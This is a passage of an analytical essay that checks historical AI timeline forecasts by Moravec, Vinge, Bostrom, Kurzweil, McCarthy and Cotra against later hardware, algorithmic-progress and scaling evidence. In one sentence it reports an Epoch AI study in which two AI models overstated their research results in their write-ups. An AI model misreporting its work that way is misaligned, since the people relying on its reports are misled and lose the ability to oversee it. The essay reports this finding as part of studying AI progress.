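The larger disagreement is about the AI date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec presents *Mind Children* as a forecast of "strong AI" in about 2010. The fictional Moravec reasons that the brain does 10^13 operations per second, that supercomputers will do as much by about 2010, and that AI should therefore arrive then. Even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only seven years.

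Several people objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the dialogue most likely rested on a misreading of Moravec, whom he took to mean something like 2010 to 2030 with wide error bars. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed Moravec's 1988 book and found a forecast of human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer within forty years, and what looked like a forecast that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty. Others pointed to a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have held a different view in 1988 from the one he published in 1998.

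The evidence from 1988 is against Yudkowsky. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes the opening of *Mind Children*, where Moravec wrote that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years". The publisher's description on the book's LibraryThing page has machines reaching human equivalence within forty years, and not only in reasoning. By then Moravec no longer expected anyone to devote a supercomputer to AI, so he is very unlikely to have meant the 2010 supercomputer as his forecast for AI. His forecast is best read as 2028 for the first human-equivalent machines and 2038 for common ones.

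Ten years earlier, Moravec had predicted AI for 2010 using a different argument. In *The Endless Frontier* he observed that engineers had developed electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, roughly in step with the intervals between major advances in the evolution of nervous systems. He concluded by analogy that "we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010". That forecast failed, and it did not depend on the price of computers.

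Yudkowsky also credits Moravec with nearly getting the hardware right, on the grounds that a supercomputer first did 10 trillion operations per second in 2008. That date is several years too late. Moravec wrote in 2004 that several machines already exceeded 10 trillion, and one of them had cost about $6 million. Supercomputers first reached 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations per second in 2008.

Moravec's later AI dates are close together. In a 1995 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he expected robots to surpass people in about fifty years. The description of his 1999 book *Robot* predicts that machines will reach human level by 2040 and exceed it by 2050. He gave the 2040 date again in *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article from the same year, although its subtitle predicts that robots will only be starting to rival human intelligence by 2050.

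### Vinge and Bostrom

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied on the hardware trend without making his own estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. To avoid the charge that AI is always thirty years away, he also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

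Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines agreed with Moravec that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute so much that computers could be ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge allowed that if this last group was right, the singularity might never come, which was a clearer statement of what would prove him wrong than most forecasters of the time gave.

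Bostrom's 1998 paper is the most careful of the early forecasts. For the brain's computing power, he took Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound and his own estimate of 10^17, based on simulating every neuron, as an upper bound. Assuming that computer speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, he expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for access to such power. He warned that Moore's law had little predictive value more than about fifteen years ahead.

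For the software, Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by 2012. That year, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded much of the field to adopt such networks. The year matched his guess by luck, since the advance did not come by the route he expected. AlexNet's designers trained its roughly 650,000 neurons by backpropagation, a method Bostrom considered biologically unrealistic and thought would not scale beyond a few thousand.

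Bostrom revisited his paper in several postscripts. In 2000 he expected IBM's Blue Gene to exceed 10^15 operations per second around 2005, but supercomputers did not reach that speed until 2008. In October 2005 he noted that Blue Gene/L had attained 2.6 × 10^14, passing Moravec's estimate, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he explained that he had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it. He put the overall probability at less than 50%, so the paper should not be counted as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive by then.

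### Kurzweil

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected a supercomputer to reach that capacity around 2010 and a $1,000 device around 2020, and a machine to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10^16 and moved the supercomputer to the early 2010s, but kept 2020 for the $1,000 machine and 2029 for the Turing test. He added 2045 for the "singularity", when machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humanity.

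In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil cut his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^16 to about 10^14 operations per second because neurons fire much less often than he had assumed, which the evidence supports. But without that revision his hardware forecast would have failed, since $1,000 did not buy anything close to 10^16 operations per second by 2020.

Kurzweil lowered his C by a factor of 200 over 25 years but kept his AI date at 2029. At the yearly doubling he favoured, that change should have made the date more than seven years earlier. The date evidently depended less on the hardware arithmetic than his presentation suggests, unless his other assumptions happened to change by just enough to cancel the difference.

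In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human and also do well when the judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem. This is far harder than the five minutes of questioning in Turing's forecast.

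### When the machines arrived

The table below shows when the fastest supercomputer, and then a chip that an individual might buy, first reached each speed. Where more than one measure is available, the supercomputer dates are based on measured performance on a standard benchmark of 64-bit arithmetic, and the chip dates on a manufacturer's peak figure at lower precision, which makes the chips look better than they should in the comparison.

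| Operations per second | Supercomputer | Affordable chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Earth Simulator, 2002 (ASCI White by peak speed, 2000) | Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, 2017, $699 |
| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | Nvidia RTX 3080, 2020, $699, with 16-bit numbers; RTX 5090, 2025, $1,999, with 32-bit numbers |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner, 2008 | None yet at 16 bits |
| 10^16 | K computer, 2011 | None yet |
| 10^17 | Summit, 2018 | None yet |

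Graphics cards priced at $699 reached 10^13 operations per second, and later 10^14 with 16-bit numbers, about fifteen years after record-breaking supercomputers did. The delay has since grown. The Roadrunner supercomputer is eighteen years old, and no $1,000 chip matches it at 16 bits.

Measured against this, the supercomputer forecasts did very well. Both of Bostrom's ranges contain the actual dates. In 1988 Moravec forecast a $10 million machine capable of 10^13 operations per second by 2010, and one existed by 2004. In 1998 he expected the successors of the biggest machines to exceed 10^14 within a decade, and Blue Gene/L did so in seven years. The Foresight Institute put the price of a Blue Gene of that class at $30 million, in line with his "tens of millions". In 1999 Kurzweil forecast 2 × 10^16 around 2010, which was about three years too early, but the revised date he gave in 2005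 was right.

Supercomputers are the easier target, though, because governments can make up for slower chips by spending more. The US government paid $94 million for a leading machine in the late 1990s, and Japan spent about ten times that on Fugaku. Moravec's forecasts hold up even though they fixed the price at $1,000. Hardware capable of 10^13 operations per second reached that price thirteen years before his 2030 deadline, and 10^14 followed in the 2020s, as he predicted. The 10^14 forecast also holds up under a stricter test that counts only 32-bit operations. The graphics card that passes it sold for $1,999 in 2025, roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, although that price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

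Kurzweil's forecast of a brain-equivalent $1,000 machine is the one that clearly failed. In 2020, $1,000 bought about 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits, a hundredth of the target he set in 2005 and less than a hundredth of the one he set in 1999. If price-performance doubles every two years from now on, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second around 2040. Kurzweil used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power than Moravec and assumed faster growth in price-performance, but that growth slowed.

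### The AI dates at the end of 2026

Turing's forecast for 2000 and Moravec's 1978 forecast of truly smart machines by 2010 both missed their dates, though machines met Turing's a quarter of a century late. Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023 without it, but the latest date he gave was 2030. Most of the other forecasts are not yet due.

| Forecast | Hardware and date | Hardware outcome | AI date | Status, December 2026 |
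|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10^9 bits of storage, about 2000 | Early, by 1995 | About 2000, for the five-minute imitation game | Missed; met about 2025 |
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12 for $10 million, by 2000 | Right | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million before 2010, for $1,000 by 2030 | Both early, 2004 and 2017 | 2028 to 2038 | Not due |
| Vinge, 1993 | No C of his own; parity between 2002 and 2032 | Depends on C | 2005 to 2030, superhuman | Not due |
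| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000, 2020s | Right | About 2040 to 2050 | Not due |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputer: 10^14 by 2004–2008, 10^17 by 2015–2024 | Right, 2005 and 2018 | Under 50% by 2033, superintelligence | Not due |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000, about 2020 | Missed by a factor of over 100 | 2029 | Not due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16: supercomputer in early 2010s, $1,000 about 2020 | Right for the supercomputer, missed for $1,000 | 2029 | Not due |
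| Kurzweil, 2024 | 10^14, already available | Right, but not a forecast | 2029 | Not due |

How close the open forecasts are to coming true depends on the kind of work considered. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). By that measure, AI has surpassed almost everyone. But human-level AI has to cover the full range of intellectual work, and the evidence on AI research, which developers have strong reason to automate, is mixed.

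In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, which made the test easier. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

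Google DeepMind's own figures from October 2026 point the same way. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Seven weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Either things changed quickly or he was using a looser standard than the report. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI speeds up AI development overall by a factor of about 1.7. If they are right, AI already helps researchers a lot but cannot replace them, and human-level AI had not arrived by December 2026. Kurzweil's forecast date of 2029 and Vinge's of 2030 remain possible.

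Moravec also made intermediate forecasts, whose dates have now passed. He expected four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, a schedule he got by matching the brains of lizards, mice, monkeys and people to the steady rise in computing power. He predicted that small robot vacuum cleaners would reach homes by 2005, and that by 2010 there would be "universal robots" the size of a person, with lizard-like minds running at 5,000 MIPS, that people could program for almost any simple chore. iRobot began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, ahead of his date, though it bumped its way around a room instead of mapping it as he had envisaged. The universal robots did not appear. An ordinary desktop processor ran at more than 50,000 MIPS by 2010, so the hardware for a lizard-like mind was plentiful and cheap, but nobody had developed the software these robots needed.

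Moravec's software premise failed this test, which is the fairest available because he chose the threshold, the animal and the year himself. He had partly expected this, writing that his time scale was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". He was more successful in predicting the order in which machines would acquire skills. His 1998 article pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising water slowly covers, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines have acquired skill in mathematics before housework, as he predicted, but they learned to converse earlier than his landscape would suggest.

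### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy thought this whole way of forecasting was mistaken, and he told Moravec so at the start. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he argued that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. He also argued that nothing guaranteed existing ideas would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

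McCarthy also argued that if speed were the only obstacle, a slow computer should still be able to do the job slowly. By Moravec's own estimate, the laboratory's computer would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to fully process one picture of a million points. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer model would need only nine hours, "so the brute force solution of the vision problem should be demonstrable". No one had demonstrated it, so McCarthy rejected as false Moravec's sentence saying that researchers knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. Moravec kept the sentence in the 1978 version.

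Moravec replied from his experience with a robot that steered by camera. He was held back by the time it took to test changes to the program, not by the time it took to process one picture. Each test required tens of pictures and took hours, and many promising ideas would have made each run ten or a hundred times longer. He argued that researchers with slow machines could try too few ideas to discover which ones worked. Later, in a 1998 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most of what people know how to do is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and a comparable store of knowledge.

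Recognising one image with AlexNet takes about 1.4 billion operations. A computer doing a million per second could in principle have done that in under half an hour, if it had had some two hundred times more memory than the laboratory's PDP-10, so to that extent McCarthy's slow demonstration was possible in 1976. But training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken the same computer about 15,000 years, so nobody could have found the program then.

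Chess gives McCarthy a bit more support. Moravec liked to cite Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a case where a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined had taken computers from hopeless to champion. But nine years later, the program Deep Fritz beat the next world champion on a personal computer. It examined only about 8 million positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million, and better programming made up for much of the difference.

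McCarthy's second claim has held up best. In 2008, Roadrunner reached 10^15 operations per second, a billion times the speed of a 1976 laboratory computer, and the AI programs of the day would not have come near human intelligence on it. His first claim is harder to judge, since no one can prove that a brilliant enough program for an old computer doesn't exist. But nobody has written one in the fifty years since, and the systems that came closest to human abilities needed enormous amounts of computation to train.

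## Measurements of how far more computing improved AI

Moravec supported the software premise by listing what robot vision programs had done at each computer speed. At 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line on a mottled background. At 10 MIPS, it could follow a complex grey patch, which is enough to guide a cruise missile, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. About 1,000 MIPS gave a robot a coarse three-dimensional sense of its surroundings. Finding objects in a cluttered scene took roughly an hour at 10 MIPS, so a 10,000-MIPS machine could do it in under four seconds.

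The methods used by the programs on Moravec's list changed as computers got faster. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, programmers built detectors for the parts of letters by hand, and their programs could read most printed text. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, researchers wrote programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec thought faster machines called for more learning, which is plausible, but his list doesn't show how well the hand-built detectors would have done at 100 MIPS, or a learning program at 10. He also listed only programs that worked, so the list doesn't show how often researchers had enough speed and still failed.

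Moravec's most famous data point was Deep Blue. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position they examined, so he rated Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the match as support for the estimate. But the fraction depends on the program. By the same conversion, Deep Fritz played at world-champion level in 2006 with about 130,000 MIPS, or 1/800 of a brain. In a more extreme example of Moravec's, a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer in 1996 and settled a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. That took about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, or a second and a half of brain time by his measure.

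While most AI programs were limited to about 1 MIPS, computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines, and chess programs kept improving. Chess programmers and other AI researchers worked in the same years with the same general knowledge of programming, so the difference in hardware probably mattered. But Moravec himself noted that the prestige of chess also attracted talented programmers and machine designers.

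### Separating hardware from methods

A cleaner test is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in 2020 for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) report in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that programs from 2019 on 1999-era machines solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on 2019 machines, so two decades of better methods helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. They also describe how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits at its original size and cut its errors by 60% using modern training methods.

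Few fields allow such a swap, so Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, mostly had to estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the expected contribution of faster hardware from a field's total progress.

| Area | Progress | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 5–15% a year in competitions | None, since contests fixed the hardware |
| Chess | About 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, for four decades | About half, very uncertain |
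| Go | About one handicap stone a year, for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year, for two decades | Unclear; computing power rose 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
| Mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation | Speed roughly doubled each year | None, since the tests used the same hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

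Overall, Grace estimated that the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware. She advised treating such figures as optimistic, because people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast. In SAT, for example, progress looked much faster on problems that researchers picked afterwards than in the competitions.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes 49 to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. In all five, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power, so each equal gain meant multiplying it again. If that holds generally, forecasters can expect more hardware to help, but not in proportion to the computing power added.

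### The same result with less computation

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They set that level at the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, whose five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of photographs. They trained later designs and counted the FLOP each one used to reach that accuracy. By 2019 a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, equivalent to a halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass.

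The exact factor depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its designers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the networks adjusted during training, which often altered the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Progress was faster on other tasks. The computation needed for one translation benchmark fell 61-fold in three years.

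Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown thought that their estimate, a 44-fold reduction in the computation needed to match AlexNet, was probably too low as a measure of all algorithmic progress on image classification. The estimate starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. Nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it.

Hernandez and Brown estimated effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency on the AlexNet task rose 25-fold, so effective compute grew about 7.5 million-fold. Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, accounts for only an eightfold increase over that period. Nearly all the growth in physical compute came from developers spending more and using more chips at once.

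### Language models

Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate for language models, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula in which error falls as developers add parameters and data, and in which newer methods need less of both to reach the same error. They estimated that the computation needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

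At that rate, better algorithms would have given a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew roughly a millionfold. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in prediction to scale and the rest to algorithms. They were wary of the 22,000-fold figure because the gain between any two models in their data was less than 10,000-fold. They also warned that new methods and larger models had tended to arrive together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

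Ho has since become more doubtful. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he reviews estimates whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. With updated data, the confidence interval around his own threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64. His best guess is now tenfold a year, counting the additional training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

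Some of the fastest estimated rates of progress may reflect developers training small models on the output of large ones. The usual accounting leaves out the computation that went into the large model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Counting only that 3% would suggest that the computation needed had fallen more than thirtyfold, but making DistilBERT this way required training the larger model first.

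Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that computation mattered more for reaching new levels of performance than for matching old ones. They analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. Training compute for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold in that period, while improvements in methods shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The paper attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computation. For small models, methods mattered more than computation, and the computation that major developers needed for a modest score fell 50-fold.

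Computation is a much poorer predictor of any single model's performance. It explained only about a third of the differences among all 809 models, and one company could train two models whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 40.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small model as in a large one. In the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and new methods shift the line without changing its slope. If new methods make the line steeper instead, a method that saves only a small proportion of the computation in a small model can save a much larger proportion in a large one.

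For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. The researchers then compared two designs at several sizes: the LSTM, a standard network for language before 2017, and the Transformer, on which today's language models are based. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

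Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023 and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of this gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. The benefit of both changes depends on scale.

The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, from the largest LSTM they trained to the computing budgets of 2023. They also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs. But their experiments directly showed the gap between LSTMs and Transformers widening with scale. This makes any single rate of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. By their calculation, the same series of models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

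Better data may account for much of the rest. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) tested combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025 by training small models. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The study suggests that better designs mattered mainly because they stopped very large training runs from breaking down, which let developers use more computation.

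All this favours a weaker form of the software premise, in which hardware helps researchers find the software. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team and published by Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. Moravec had argued much the same in his reply to McCarthy. The question of what share of progress came from hardware may therefore have no good answer. When a method works only at scale, its gain depends on both software and hardware, and any division of credit between them is a matter of convention.

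### Scaling laws and longer answers

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they increased its training compute over several orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this scaling law in 2022, concluding that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Their formula is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, halving the removable part of the error takes about 1,700 times as much computation. The general pattern has mostly held since. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used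 earlier models to estimate the highest score developers could reach with a given amount of training compute, then checked the estimates against later models. On four of six tests the estimates stayed accurate to within 2%, measured by the share of later models that scored below the estimated maximum, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising.

Scaling laws of this kind describe training, but developers have also improved results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, generates a long series of intermediate steps before it replies. Epoch AI estimates that early models of this type gained roughly as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute, though each answer costs more to produce. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) notes that the length of the tasks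 AI could complete began to grow faster at about the same time.

These gains did not depend on larger base models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's improvements came from later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts.

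Deep Blue already spent computation on each move, searching an average of fourteen half-moves ahead. The new development was a general-purpose model that could make good use of extra time on each answer. This counts somewhat against the software premise, because hardware capable of running long answers existed before 2024, but developers still had to work out how to train models to benefit from it.

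### One history

The effect of more computing on AI is hard to isolate, because nobody can rerun the past fifteen years with cheap computers and no investment boom. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, and almost everything else that might improve AI grew with it. Hernandez and Brown cite a rise in private investment in AI start-ups from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses estimates in which the research workforce, the computing available for experiments and the efficiency of algorithms all roughly triple each year. Because these inputs grew together, a statistical model can fit the record well and still be wrong about which of them caused the improvement.

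Ho reached the threefold estimate by treating all developers as equally skilled at any given time, though some plainly have better methods and data than others. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower, and Ho accepts that the objection may be devastating. Experiments such as Gundlach's avoid the problem by changing one thing at a time, but they use models far smaller than the frontier models that matter most. No one has run a comparable experiment at the frontier, because a single training run there is too expensive to repeat just to find out what caused the improvement.

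### A human lifetime of computation

One can also test the software premise by comparing the training of an AI system with the learning of a person. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, then over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, it performs:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Developers passed this total around the start of 2022. Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* gives 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP for Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Google's PaLM in April 2022. With Moravec's lower figure, they passed it earlier, since Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* counts 11 models that had exceeded 10^23 FLOP by 2020.

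| Assumed speed of the brain, FLOP/s | Total over 10^9 seconds | Training runs that exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^23 | Eleven by 2020 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | PaLM, April 2022 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | Grok 3, February 2025 |
| 10^19 | 10^28 | None yet listed |

PaLM could write fluent prose and working computer code, and Google reported that it could explain jokes and solve 58% of a set of school mathematics problems. It was far more general than any program of ten years earlier, but it could not do an ordinary office job unaided. GPT-4, trained with about 21 lifetimes of computation, passed a simulated bar exam in 2023 but still made basic mistakes. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 500 lifetimes, but human-level AI had not arrived by December 2026.

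If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods developers had, and the strict form of the software premise is false. A defender of the premise can choose a higher figure for the brain. At 10^17 FLOP/s, developers passed the threshold less than two years ago, and at 10^19 they would reach it in about mid-2027 if training compute kept growing fivefold a year. The record can't rule out the premise at these higher figures without an independent measurement of C.

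The comparison also equates two very different kinds of learning. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person more than 4,000 years to read without stopping. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. But evolution had already shaped the basic structure of the child's brain, and the calculation does not count that process.

Even so, the timing fits better than one would expect from McCarthy's view. Machines that could converse on almost any subject appeared while training runs were crossing the range of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP implied by Carlsmith's estimates. The match could be partly luck, because the range is wide and developers needed six or seven years to cross it at recent rates. Moravec's gap of ten to twenty-five years between hardware and human-level AI would end between 2032 and 2047 if counted from PaLM.

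## Cotra's 2020 forecast and how each of its inputs turned out

Comparing training runs with a human lifetime is the simplest version of a method that Ajeya Cotra developed in much more detail. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation and major funder of AI safety work, which asked her in 2020 to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Moravec and Kurzweil had based their forecasts on the brain's computing speed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI.

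In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main graphs without the rest of the report. The report was influential anyway. One early reader compared its role in AI forecasting to that of climate models in climate forecasting, because people who disagreed with an input could substitute their own and see how the forecast changed.

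### The training requirement

The forecast asks in what year some project could first afford to train a transformative model. Cotra meant a single AI model that, once developers ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite human-level AI, because a model might have that effect and still be worse than people at some kinds of work. The condition for affording one is:

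spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ R

Here R is the number of FLOP that training would take with 2020 methods, and the left-hand side is effective compute. Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of "training" produces general intelligence, and considered six ways to estimate how much, which she called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor bases R on the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. With Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, that is 10^24 FLOP, but Cotra's median was 10^28. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, she went higher because engineered products are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also reasoned that a low figure would have implied a good chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, already used enough computation to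 transform the world, and investors would presumably have noticed if such a valuable technology were that close.

Cotra guessed that AI in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. This is a good objection because the model counts algorithmic progress from 2020, so its starting estimate should reflect how good the algorithms were that year.

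At the other extreme, the evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The median estimate was 10^41 FLOP, nearly seventeen orders of magnitude more than Google used to train PaLM. Critics pointed out that this counts only the neurons and leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

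Most of the weight went to three anchors based on neural networks. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about as much computation as the brain for each "subjective second", the time it takes a model to process as much data as a person does in one second. A person reads three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is three or four words. She then assumed that the model would have as many parameters as existing neural networks of that speed, and used scaling laws to estimate how many examples it would take to train them. Roughly:

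R = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × length of an example in subjective seconds

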